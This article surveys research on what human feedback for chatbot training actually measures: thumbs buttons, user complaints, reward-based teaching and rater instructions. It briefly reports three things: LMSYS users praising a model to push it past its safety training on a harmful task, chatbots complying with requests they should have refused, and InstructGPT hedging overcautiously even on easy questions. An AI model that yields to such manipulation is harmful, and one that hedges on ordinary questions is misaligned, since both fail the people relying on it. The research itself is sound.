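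Facebook lowered the weight in stages and set Angry to zero in September 2020, while Love and Sad counted as two Likes each. The Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were as active as before. Although users had distinguished anger from love, the ranking formula had treated both as engagement for three years. Because Facebook had stored the reactions separately, it could correct the weight of one without discarding the rest, which would have been impossible with a single count of approvals.

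### Who uses the extra buttons

Extra buttons only help if people use them, and most Facebook users kept to Like. *Measuring the Diversity of Facebook Reactions to Research* (2020) found about ten times as many Likes as any other reaction to research articles. Almost 99% of the articles had at least one Like. The interface probably accounts for some of the gap, since Like takes one click and the other reactions are in a menu that opens when the user hovers over the Like button. Like is also the oldest and most general button, so most of the ambiguity remains in the most popular category.

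Participation on the two-vote forums is harder to measure. The comment about Jeff Bezos had 11 overall votes and 7 agreement votes when the puzzled user wrote about it. In LessWrong's early trial, one person cast many more agreement votes than overall votes, because they had an opinion on many comments that were merely "OK" as contributions. Another was more reluctant to agree than to upvote, because they had no direct knowledge of the events under discussion. These anecdotes suggest that some people answer only one of the questions, so a gap between karma and agreement may reflect a difference in who voted.

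An easy way to disagree may also replace more informative feedback. One LessWrong user worried that pressing "disagree" would satisfy the urge to object, when previously they'd have had to write a reply and work out exactly what they were objecting to. Another felt hurt by negative agreement scores, which bothered them more than ordinary downvotes, and expected to comment less, even though the forums' designers had meant disagreement to carry no penalty.

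In the "Respect" experiment, participation rose in one of the four cases, and the label made no difference to how long people spent on the comments. They averaged 130 seconds, including a compulsory 30. Changing one word on a button adds no work for raters, but they still can't record two judgments about the same comment.

Extra buttons have most clearly separated agreement from approval, at least for comments where people's two votes point in different directions. Amusement, sadness and anger can also have their own counts, if the system that uses them keeps them apart. Quality, relevance and gratitude mostly still share a button. Developers can add more distinctions by asking raters to score AI responses on several attributes, but they have to check for the same halo effect. Apart from the Community Notes option for posts that need no note, these systems give raters no clear way to record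 whether they accept the framing. In the fence example, two votes wouldn't show whether the user thought the chatbot should have questioned the accusation before writing the letter.

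## What do chatbot users think they are rating?

A typical chatbot puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each response without explaining what a click refers to or what it's for. Few researchers have asked users how they read those buttons. Frik and colleagues did so in a study with eBay. They first inspected 40 products, then had 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and legal staff, assess the feedback tools in a dozen of them. Finally, they interviewed 13 eBay users by video. Each user watched a clip of one of eBay's AI features and imagined that it had gone wrong, for example by giving an inaccurate or offensive answer. The user then tried to report the problem to eBay on a clickable mock-up while thinking aloud.

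### The response or the whole feature

These users disagreed about whether the thumbs rated the latest output or the whole feature. Placing the thumbs on top of a generated image helped only a little. People were more likely to think they were rating that image, but not everyone did. When a response combined text with recommended listings, some people thought they were rating only the listings, others the listings and the text, and others the whole feature. The eBay employees were just as divided, even though their jobs included designing or advising on AI features.

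Each part of a response could have its own thumbs, but the employees expected users to confuse the different pairs, and anyone with an opinion about the whole response would have to click more. Frik and colleagues recommend a label that says what the user is rating, such as "Share feedback on image". Some users thought this would help with complicated responses, but the study doesn't measure how much it would reduce the disagreement.

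Users' confusion about what they are rating matters because a reward model counts every click as a rating of one particular response. Suppose a user is tired of a chatbot repeatedly forgetting their address and gives a thumbs-down to a good letter it wrote about a fence. Training will lower the letter's score, and the rating won't record the complaint about forgetting.

### A vote or a way to report a problem

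The eBay users readily chose the thumbs when they imagined an unhelpful or irrelevant answer. To report something more serious, some skipped the thumbs and looked through menus for a "report" option or a customer support link, or wanted to tell the chatbot itself, expecting it to ask for details. A company that counts thumbs-down clicks could therefore undercount its most serious failures.

The alternatives to thumbs also had problems. When the researchers added a flag, some users couldn't tell how it differed from a thumbs-down. A text link without thumbs was easier to miss and didn't allow a quick vote. Adding words to the thumbs worked better. From the label "Give feedback", many users understood that the thumbs led to a form and weren't only for voting. Some existing products had vague labels instead, such as "Report" or "How'd we do?". Frik and colleagues advise against "Helpful" and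 "Like" because these words could steer people towards judging usefulness or looks and away from problems such as bias. Stroud and colleagues' experiment with the "Respect" button supports the idea that a label can change what people click on.

Companies can use a form to ask why users clicked, but they mostly ask about complaints. Nearly all of the products with feedback tools invited negative feedback, and far fewer invited positive feedback or asked for details about it. About half of the eBay users thought a list of ready-made reasons would also be useful after a thumbs-up. Their suggestions included "accurate and relevant text", "liked the tone", "visually attractive" and "easy to use". The first is about whether the content is right, the next two are about style, and the last is about the product, but a thumbs-up without a form would record all four the same way.

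Lists of reasons can be ambiguous too. The employees found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate", and users who chose "Stereotyping or bias" also chose "Offensive or inappropriate". Most of the products didn't explain what would happen to the feedback, so users couldn't tell whether a click would help train the model for everyone or only adjust their own recommendations. They might reasonably click differently in each case.

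The sample was small, with 13 eBay users in the United States, aged 36 to 70. More than half had used the site for over 15 years, and five used its AI features less than once a year. The interviewees were reacting to imagined faults in a shopping tool rather than to answers they had needed. All the expert evaluators and two of the paper's four authors worked for eBay, which also funded the other two authors and checked the manuscript for confidential information. The two outside authors ran the user interviews to limit bias.

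### Why ChatGPT users said they gave feedback

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed a larger sample of 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these, 400 had used the thumbs, and just over half of them said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. Logs from real products show far lower rates. The survey attracted unusually keen users, partly because the researchers recruited on AI forums and screened paid participants with questions about chatbot use and feedback.

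Cooper and Zafiroglu asked about motives only among the 152 respondents who had also written a comment. They ticked every motive that applied to their latest comment and then picked the main one. The researchers gave one point for a tick and two for a main motive. Contributing to AI development scored 159, well ahead of commenting on a particular use (94), reporting a technical fault (74) and suggesting features (73). Expressing social or ethical concerns scored only 32.

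Many of the people who wrote comments saw themselves as helping to improve the system. We can't assume the same of people who only press a thumb, since writing a comment takes more effort and probably more interest in the result. The list of motives also had no option for thanking the chatbot or agreeing with it, so respondents could record those motives only under "other".

Cooper and Zafiroglu think the interface led people to focus on performance, because users rated one answer at a time and couldn't discuss it with other users. That may be right, but the survey didn't compare ChatGPT with a differently designed product, and people may simply care more about whether a tool works. Users also couldn't change a rating after sending it, so someone who gave the fence letter a thumbs-up couldn't withdraw it after learning that the fence was legal.

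Some of ChatGPT's feedback did serve the purpose these users had in mind. OpenAI collected answers that users had flagged as not factual, so the data recorded why users objected to them. It combined these with other labelled comparisons to train reward models, which made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts.

It's risky to treat the lack of a click as disapproval, as Han and colleagues' classifier did. Of the 78 survey respondents who had never sent feedback through ChatGPT, 27 hadn't known they could, and 17 were satisfied and saw no need.

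### Praise and complaints inside the conversation

Users also reveal what they think of an answer in their next message, by writing "Great job!" or asking for something the answer left out. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for such messages in two public collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from the comparison site Arena, where people go to test models. WildChat, which is closer to everyday use, comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats.

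The researchers read just over 100 conversations and labelled every user message after the first. In longer conversations, more than half of these later messages contained feedback. Praise was rare. Most of the feedback was negative, with users rephrasing their request, saying the answer was wrong, explaining how to correct it, or asking for missing information.

To find out what provokes complaints, Liu and colleagues used a language model to identify feedback in thousands more messages. Refusals explained very little, since they made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before praise as before complaints. Badly written requests may explain some complaints in LMSYS, where the requests that led to complaints were of slightly lower quality than average, but WildChat showed no such difference. They conclude that most complaints were about unsatisfactory answers. However, the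 automatic detection was unreliable, so small differences between the groups don't mean much. On the conversations labelled fully by hand, the model missed almost two-thirds of the feedback, and about four in ten of the messages it picked out contained no feedback.

In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. Some LMSYS users were trying to get around a model's safety training and praised it to encourage it to continue with a harmful task. They meant the praise to influence the next response, but training would use it as a rating of the last one. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were also the best written, so much of the praise there may have been ordinary satisfaction with a good answer to a demanding question.

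### Do complaints make good training data?

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They collected responses that users had criticised and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new ones. In one version it saw only the user's request, and in another it also saw the original response and the complaint. The researchers trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new responses. For comparison, they trained the same models on rewritten responses from randomly chosen conversations. They also tried a method that used only whether users had praised or criticised a response, making praised responses more likely and criticised ones less likely. Of these methods, this is the closest to training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

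GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench, a collection of longer and more complex requests from real users. The two benchmarks use different scales. These are the scores for Vicuna-7B with conversations from WildChat.

| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Original responses, marked only as praised or criticised | 6.15 | 24.3 |
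| Rewrites of randomly chosen responses | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Rewrites of criticised responses, made without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Rewrites of criticised responses, made using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

In one combination of model and dataset, using the complaint gave the best result on MT-Bench but left the model worse than before on WildBench. Rewrites that used the complaint did best on MT-Bench in three of the four combinations, but did worse on WildBench than both other kinds of rewrite in all four.

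Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training on past failures might help with easy tasks but not hard ones, or the problem could be that WildBench requests already say clearly what the user wants. A complaint often reveals a wish the user hadn't stated, so training on complaints may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following instructions closely. If one user complains that the fence letter is too polite, a model trained on the angrier version may write an angry letter for the next user, who wanted a polite one.

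Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such feedback helps a great deal, and that researchers have missed the benefit because they rely on language models to judge the results.

In their most controlled experiment, they had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in strong answers to 500 difficult questions. One error removed the condition from a database command, so that it would delete every user account instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked the same model to improve each answer. It fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% when simulated user feedback explained the correction. In a smaller test, it fixed 89.7% when told only that the answer was wrong. A bare thumbs-down carries about that much information, so it would give roughly a third of the benefit of a full correction.

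When models revised answers that users had complained about in real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. Yet a judge model that saw the user's request and both revisions, but not the complaint, often preferred the revision made without feedback. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose it in 34% of the real cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that judges favoured changes of style over corrections of content, and that a model was worse at recognising a correction it couldn't have made without help.

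The evidence from planted errors is much stronger than the evidence from real complaints. The researchers knew the right answer when they had planted the error, but for real complaints they could check only whether a revision did what the user had asked, which clearly favors a model that has read the complaint. The automatic check also agreed poorly with human annotation on the real conversations, with a kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for planted errors.

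These results weaken Liu and colleagues' conclusion but don't overturn it. GPT-4 graded both of their benchmarks and may have overlooked some real improvements. But the same judge gave higher MT-Bench scores to most of the models trained with complaints, so a general bias against feedback can't explain the contrast by itself. The bias would have to be worse on hard questions, which is possible because a judge is most likely to miss errors there. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also revised individual answers rather than training models. A complaint can be very useful for correcting the answer it's about without teaching a model anything that helps the next user.

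The way Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected complaints may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The complaint is useful to that user, but most people who ask for a pasta recipe don't want a vegan one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model remove personal complaints like this, and it judged that only 47.9% of the feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the model's verdicts in a sample. Liu and colleagues didn't filter out personal complaints, so they may have kept many of them. A thumbs-down on the recipe would be even harder to filter, because it wouldn't mention vegan food. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also discarded praise, so their findings don't show whether a thumbs-up is useful.

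### Teaching with a reward button

Well before chatbots had thumbs-up buttons, researchers had found that people use approval for more than scoring. In the 2000s and 2010s, several groups let people train simulated animals and robots with rewards and punishments. The learning algorithms of the time generally treated this feedback as a score, which meant that the same behaviour should earn the same reward whenever it occurred.

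Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested that assumption by watching people train a simulated robot. They found that trainers also used rewards to guide the robot towards what it should do next. An algorithm that treats every reward as feedback on the last action will wrongly credit that action when the reward was meant as guidance. Thomaz and Breazeal returned to the subject in *Teachable robots* (2008).

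Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked whether trainers want a learner to collect as many rewards as it can or to interpret them as feedback on what it did. Participants helped teach virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering a garden. If a trainer rewards each step towards the house, a dog that takes a reward to mean "that was right" will reach the house, but a dog that maximises rewards may never go in, because it can walk back along the path and earn the same rewards again. A trainer who expects the dog to maximise rewards should avoid creating such a loop, for example by punishing backward steps enough to cancel the gain.

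Each participant watched 24 dogs take one step each and responded on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one loop that a dog would gain from repeating. The researchers checked this partly against the participants' own views of which combinations a dog would enjoy. Nobody saw a dog exploit a loop, because each dog took only one step. But in later experiments people trained a program that learned from their feedback as they gave it, and they still strongly tended to use rewards as messages.

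The participants also used feedback in different ways. Fifteen mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, as if to say that the dog was allowed to be there. A thumbs-up is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean that a response is exactly right or only that it's acceptable.

Approval also depends on what the trainer has come to expect. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed this with another virtual dog, which had to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. Participants first watched two rounds in which the dog behaved badly, passably or well. In the third round, every dog took the same passable route, which avoided the forbidden squares but wasn't the shortest. Participants rated the first step of that route on a scale from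 −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 among people who had seen the dog behave badly, −18.3 among those who had seen it behave passably, and −10.8 among those who had seen it behave well.

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the value of what the learner usually does in that situation. If an action is worth 6 and the learner's usual behaviour is worth 4, the advantage is +2 and the trainer rewards it. Once the learner's usual behaviour is worth 8, the same action has an advantage of −2 and the trainer punishes it. A trainer also has less reason to reward a good habit as it becomes normal, because its advantage shrinks to zero.

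When an algorithm treats this kind of feedback as a plain score, a reward can make the rewarded behaviour less likely. One of the researchers trained a small robot using an existing program called TAMER, which treats each reward as an estimate of what an action is worth. The trainer used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and also taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still and the trainer gave it one reward. The robot then drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so TAMER had lowered its estimate for staying still until moving forward had the higher estimate.

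MacGlashan and colleagues' own algorithm, COACH, avoided this because it treats any reward as a reason to do more of what was rewarded, but its performance still depends on how people give feedback. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH could perform poorly with each of the three feedback styles they analysed, including the advantage. They proposed a variant and proved that it works with all three.

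A trainer's silence was also hard to interpret. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), reports that some trainers mostly reward and others mostly punish, and that a trainer's instructions can change what doing nothing means. For example, silence from a trainer who mostly punishes mistakes means approval.

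Unlike these trainers, chatbot users haven't been told to teach and don't see the model change after a click, so fewer of them may be trying to guide it. But they can still judge a response against what they're used to. After three useless drafts of the fence letter, a user may give a passable fourth a thumbs-up, while someone used to better letters gives the same draft a thumbs-down. A preference pair largely avoids this problem because the rater brings the same expectations to both responses. When a user rates a single response, the reward model's input may include the three earlier drafts, but it doesn't include what the user has come to expect from other conversations.

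## What are paid raters told to judge?

Unlike most users, paid raters get instructions, which let a company specify what to judge and which criterion takes priority when two conflict. Four published sets of instructions from 2022 to 2024 handle this very differently. Today's raters work from newer instructions.

### When helpfulness and truth conflict

To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes part of the contractors' guide, under which a response should be helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful response follows the user's intention, even if the user has worded the question badly. A truthful one contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. For example, if someone asks why Hillary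 Clinton went to jail, the response should say that she didn't, rather than call the matter unclear.

The guide also ranks truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases. Raters should favour the more helpful response only if it's much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task isn't in a high-stakes area such as therapy or legal advice. In borderline cases, they should ask themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

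But OpenAI used this ranking only for its final evaluations. When contractors labelled the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first, because teaching a model when to refuse a request involved difficult decisions that the researchers left for later. The reward model was therefore trained on judgments that followed different priorities from those used to test the finished chatbot.

The change could reverse a vote on the fence request. Under the training rule, a rater would probably choose B, since the user asked for a letter and B is one. Under the evaluation rule, the same rater would have a good reason to choose A, because B states as fact something that may be false, and a complaint about a breach of the law is close to legal advice. Still, the guide doesn't make the right choice clear. It warns against information of "questionable authenticity", but its example is a premise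 that anyone can check, and a rater has no way to look up whether this fence is legal.

Anthropic gave its raters more freedom, largely letting them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers hoped that a variety of opinions would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes crowdworkers who wrote their own messages to a chatbot and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. In a separate task, they tried to provoke the chatbot into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The researchers chose their regular workers for the quality and variety of their conversations, and did not test whether the workers' judgments agreed with anyone else's.

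Anthropic was stricter about honesty. It told the workers that "lying isn't helpful", and in its longer instructions it asked them to check specific claims and never reward a false one. In a message to the regular workers, it suggested asking nonsense questions, such as why it's important to include machine screws when cooking pasta, and said that the model should learn to contradict the user. Yet instructions like these can have little effect on which responses raters choose. The workers often preferred responses with broken web links, which are among the easiest falsehoods to catch.

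Because the two tasks were separate, the workers seldom had to weigh helpfulness against harm, although the helpfulness instructions said the AI should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. Engineers mostly made that trade-off later, when they mixed the two datasets.

A crowdworker who typed the fence request would probably have made up the fence, so it would be illegal because the worker said so, which favours B. A worker who remembered the message about pasta might choose A. Either choice would fit Anthropic's instructions. OpenAI's contractors, by contrast, mostly judged responses to strangers' requests, so they had to guess what each stranger wanted.

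### Asking about one thing at a time

The other two sets of instructions divide the judgment into parts. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) sets out 23 rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. A rater saw one rule, tried to steer Sparrow into breaking it, and then rated whether it had done so on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The rule gave the rater a specific criterion, but in another task raters picked the "best" response, which left the criterion open.

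Several of Sparrow's rules apply to the fence request. Sparrow mustn't give specific legal advice, but it may answer general questions about the law, so A's remark about fence heights seems acceptable. A might still break the rule that Sparrow must clearly address what the user asks. Sparrow also mustn't make assumptions about the user and may draw only conclusions "supported by the dialogue". The user said the fence was illegal, so B might pass even if the fence is legal. B also ends by threatening a lawsuit, and the rater would have to decide whether the rule against threatening statements covers a threat that the user will send.

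The researchers had similar trouble applying their own rules. When some of them discussed Sparrow's replies to a user who wanted help finding a boyfriend, one thought Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. Another pointed out that it had only assumed the user wanted a boyfriend, and then someone else found a different fault.

Sparrow's designers use a formula during training to weigh a response's rule violations against its other merits, so raters don't have to. The formula puts the scores on comparable scales, adds the preference score to the average of the rule scores, and subtracts penalties for length and bad formatting. The designers can change this trade-off without asking the raters anything new.

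Glaese and colleagues also tested whether specific rules work better than a general one. They collected 1,078 conversations and had two raters judge each one against every rule, including a general rule against statements that could be considered harmful. The raters' chance-corrected agreement was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it broke the general one.

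Specific rules also seemed to help the reward model. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, a model that checked each rule in turn gave the first a higher risk score 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model that made a single overall judgment. But the researchers trained the two models differently, so the rules may not account for the whole difference. The general rule still helped find problems that nobody had listed. Raters tried to break it in 566 conversations, and at least 19 of these contained harms that none of the specific rules covered.

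*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia dataset that uses scales instead of rules. Raters scored every response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A rater can therefore record a conflict between two criteria without resolving it, for example by giving the fence letter a 4 for helpfulness and a 2 for correctness. Whoever trains a model on the scores can decide how much each one counts. But the rater would still have to guess whether a claim about the fence is correct, because nobody can inspect the fence. None of the five scales covers whether the response should have accepted the user's premise, so a rater who thought it shouldn't have would need to take points off for helpfulness or correctness.

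Separate scales don't guarantee separate judgments either. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.94, up from 0.85 in Nvidia's earlier dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that nearly all the newer responses were coherent, so their helpfulness depended more on factual accuracy. A halo effect could produce the same pattern, because the same person gave both scores, but it would have to be selective, since verbosity has almost no correlation with helpfulness (0.06). Whatever the explanation, the dataset contains few responses like the fence letter, which a rater might find very helpful while doubting its main claim.

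### Three roles for a rater

None of these instructions fully explains whose standards the rater should apply. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that raters can have three different roles and that developers often mix them up.

In the first role, extension, raters answer as the designers would if they had time to read everything, and the designers can overrule any answer they dislike. In the second, evidence, raters tell the designers something they might not know. This is either a fact, such as whether a medicine's dose is correct, or public opinion, such as whether people would find a joke offensive. In the third, authority, raters decide how the system should behave because they represent the people it affects. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". Designers who disagree with these raters still have a reason to follow their decisions.

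The roles call for different questions, different people and different checks. This table applies them to the fence letter, with the two kinds of evidence in separate rows:

| Role | What to ask | Who should rate | How to check the ratings | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which response best fits company policy? | People likely to judge as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' answers or with other raters | As error, so take the majority answer |
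| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, is the claim about the fence correct? | People with relevant knowledge | See whether raters agree | As a sign that someone is wrong, though the majority is often right |
| Evidence about public opinion | Would most people find this letter offensive? | A representative group, or good judges of public opinion | Don't test for agreement with designers or other raters | As real division, so keep the percentages |
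| Authority | Should a chatbot write this letter without questioning the claim? | A random or representative group | Don't test for agreement with designers or other raters | By a fair procedure, such as a majority vote, perhaps with more weight for minorities |

A single vote for A or B combines several of these questions. Whether the fence is legal is a factual matter, best judged by someone who knows the local planning rules. Whether a chatbot should question a user's premise is partly a matter of values. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the question, Coyne thinks either the designers or a representative group can properly decide. This is one reason Coyne would collect separate judgments on different qualities.

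Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI selected contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers, and Anthropic's project as evidence because it relied on the crowdworkers' own judgment. Coyne also classes Sparrow as evidence because its rules seem to ask about objective matters, but this is less convincing. Glaese and colleagues wrote the rules, gave raters practice tasks with the researchers' answers, and kept data only from raters who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks. By Coyne's criteria, testing raters against the designers' answers is a clear sign of extension.

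Some roles conflict. A company can't choose raters for agreeing with its designers and then present them as representatives of the public. Anthropic wanted its workers' own judgments but discussed difficult cases with them in a chat channel. Coyne says this diluted the workers' judgments with the researchers', though perhaps for good practical reasons. The roles of evidence and authority are easier to combine. People accept a jury's verdict, for example, both because juries tend to get the facts right and because the jurors were picked at random.

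Coyne also objects that OpenAI's guide asks for helpful, truthful and harmless responses without saying whether raters should go by company policy, community standards or their own values. The ratings could reflect a mixture of all three, and a rater might not notice the ambiguity. When OpenAI surveyed its contractors, all 19 who replied agreed that the instructions made it clear what they were supposed to do. This is only weak evidence against Coyne's objection, because raters can each find instructions clear and still interpret them differently.

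### How much the wording matters

Two experiments show that instructions can change raters' labels a great deal, although neither used chatbot responses.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive instructions, which ask for raters' own beliefs, from prescriptive ones, which ask raters to apply a belief that someone else has written down. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

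| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Agreement corrected for chance (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 74% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

The more official question alone did not change how much people agreed. Without detailed guidelines, they seem to have relied on their own opinions, and raters probably do the same when a company asks for the "better" response and says little else. Röttger and colleagues don't think either kind of instruction is always better. A researcher studying what different people find hateful needs the first kind, while a company enforcing one policy needs the second. They warn against not choosing, because the labels then show neither a clear range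 of opinions nor one consistent standard.

A company with a definite rule still has to decide how to ask raters about it. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues compared two ways of asking that ought to give the same answer. They made up a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for an apartment building and a policy for online comments. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Some participants, who didn't see the rule, said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a participant found any of the three. Others read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. There were 2,000 items for each policy, and 20 people judged every item in each way.

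People were less willing to say that an item broke the rule than to say that it had a prohibited feature. Asking about features produced more violations in all four sets. The difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. The two questions gave significantly different results for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. The gap was usually wider for items that people found hard to judge.

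Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the people who read the rule answered differently because they knew more about the situation, since a skirt might look short for an office but not for a party. They told a third group what the features were for, for example that the clothes should suit an office or school, without giving them the rule. This group's answers still differed from those of the people who judged violations. In smaller checks, it made no significant difference whether people judged the violation before or after the features, or whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it.

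The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone. Wrongly saying that a dog breaks the building's rules could get its owner into trouble, while wrongly calling it large only misdescribes the dog. Their suggestion would explain the direction of the gap, but the experiment didn't test it.

The difference carried over to models. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against people's direct judgments of violations. Classifiers trained on answers to the feature questions were less accurate and more likely to report a violation where people saw none. The drop in accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. The test favours classifiers trained on direct judgments because it treats those judgments as correct,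 but a company that wants to automate its raters' decisions would use the same standard.

HelpSteer2's correctness scale is closer to the questions about features, while Sparrow's raters judged directly whether a response broke a rule. If people judge chatbots' answers as they judged meals and dogs, a company that penalised every low correctness score would end up with a stricter chatbot than its raters would have chosen. But raters might be less lenient towards a chatbot, since a low score doesn't get anyone into trouble.

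### The case against tight guidelines

Detailed guidelines make clicks easier to interpret, but the clicks then measure how well a response meets the company's standard, which may not be what users want. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this about InstructGPT, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the guide and answered the contractors' questions about difficult cases. The contractors couldn't see where a response would end up or who would use it.

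InstructGPT tended to hedge, even on easy questions. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it listed several possible outcomes and replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their instructions, which asked contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. They didn't test this by changing the instructions, but it's plausible that a sensible rule for hard questions made the chatbot's answers to easy ones worse.

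A rule about legal claims could have a similar effect on the fence request. Suppose a company tells its raters to prefer any response that questions an accusation before repeating it. They would choose A every time, and their agreement would make the data look good. A user who had already measured the fence and read the council's rules would find A useless, but the ratings would not show this.

Those who write the guidelines may also overlook people unlike themselves. Röttger and colleagues point out that choosing one belief to apply can mean disregarding minority views, especially if nobody from the affected groups helps choose it. Coyne warns of elitism and paternalism when a few designers decide for everyone. Coyne also warns that a company that hides its part in the decision could claim it was only following its raters' judgment, even though it had told them how to judge.

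Looser instructions don't necessarily give users more influence. At an early stage of Anthropic's project, about 20 crowdworkers had produced roughly 80% of the data, so the chatbot was learning what they found helpful. Their standards were neither the company's nor the public's, and nobody had written them down. Röttger and colleagues note that written guidelines at least let outsiders see the standard and argue with it. Coyne adds that companies have a legitimate interest in how their chatbots speak, and that keeping decisions with the designers makes clear who is responsible for any harm.

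OpenAI checked whether InstructGPT suited only the contractors who had trained it. Raters who had produced none of the training data preferred it to GPT-3 about as strongly as those contractors did. But these raters came from the same suppliers and were also paid, so we can't tell from their ratings whether the customers who wrote the prompts would have ranked the responses the same way.

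## When raters disagree, are they answering different questions?

Raters given the same instructions often choose different responses. Developers usually train the reward model on the majority's choice and treat the other votes as mistakes. Some are, but a dissenter may also have judged by another criterion or understood the request differently. In that case, the vote is a sound answer to a different question, one the company didn't realize raters might be answering.

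### How often raters oppose each other

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual votes behind two datasets whose makers had released only pooled results. MultiPref contains about 10,000 preference pairs. Four raters compared each pair and could call one response significantly better, slightly better, or declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including the heavily disputed ones that Nvidia left out of its first release. Three to five raters scored each response for helpfulness, and Zhang and colleagues inferred each rater's preference from the difference between the two scores.

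A pair of responses counts as disputed here if raters preferred opposite responses, unless all the preferences were slight. By this measure, raters disputed 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters thought one response was significantly better while others thought the same of the other response.

These shares don't show that the raters meant different things, because mistakes also produce disagreement. Suppose one response in every pair really is better, and each of four raters independently picks the wrong one 12% of the time. The raters would still split on about 40% of pairs. Telling mistakes from differences in judgment requires looking at what the raters disagreed about.

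### What they disagreed about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each, with moderate agreement. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100. Here the ten causes are in four groups, according to what the raters differ on:

| Difference | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
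|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of the prompt | Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| | Whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Criterion | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Values | Safety | 16% | 0% |
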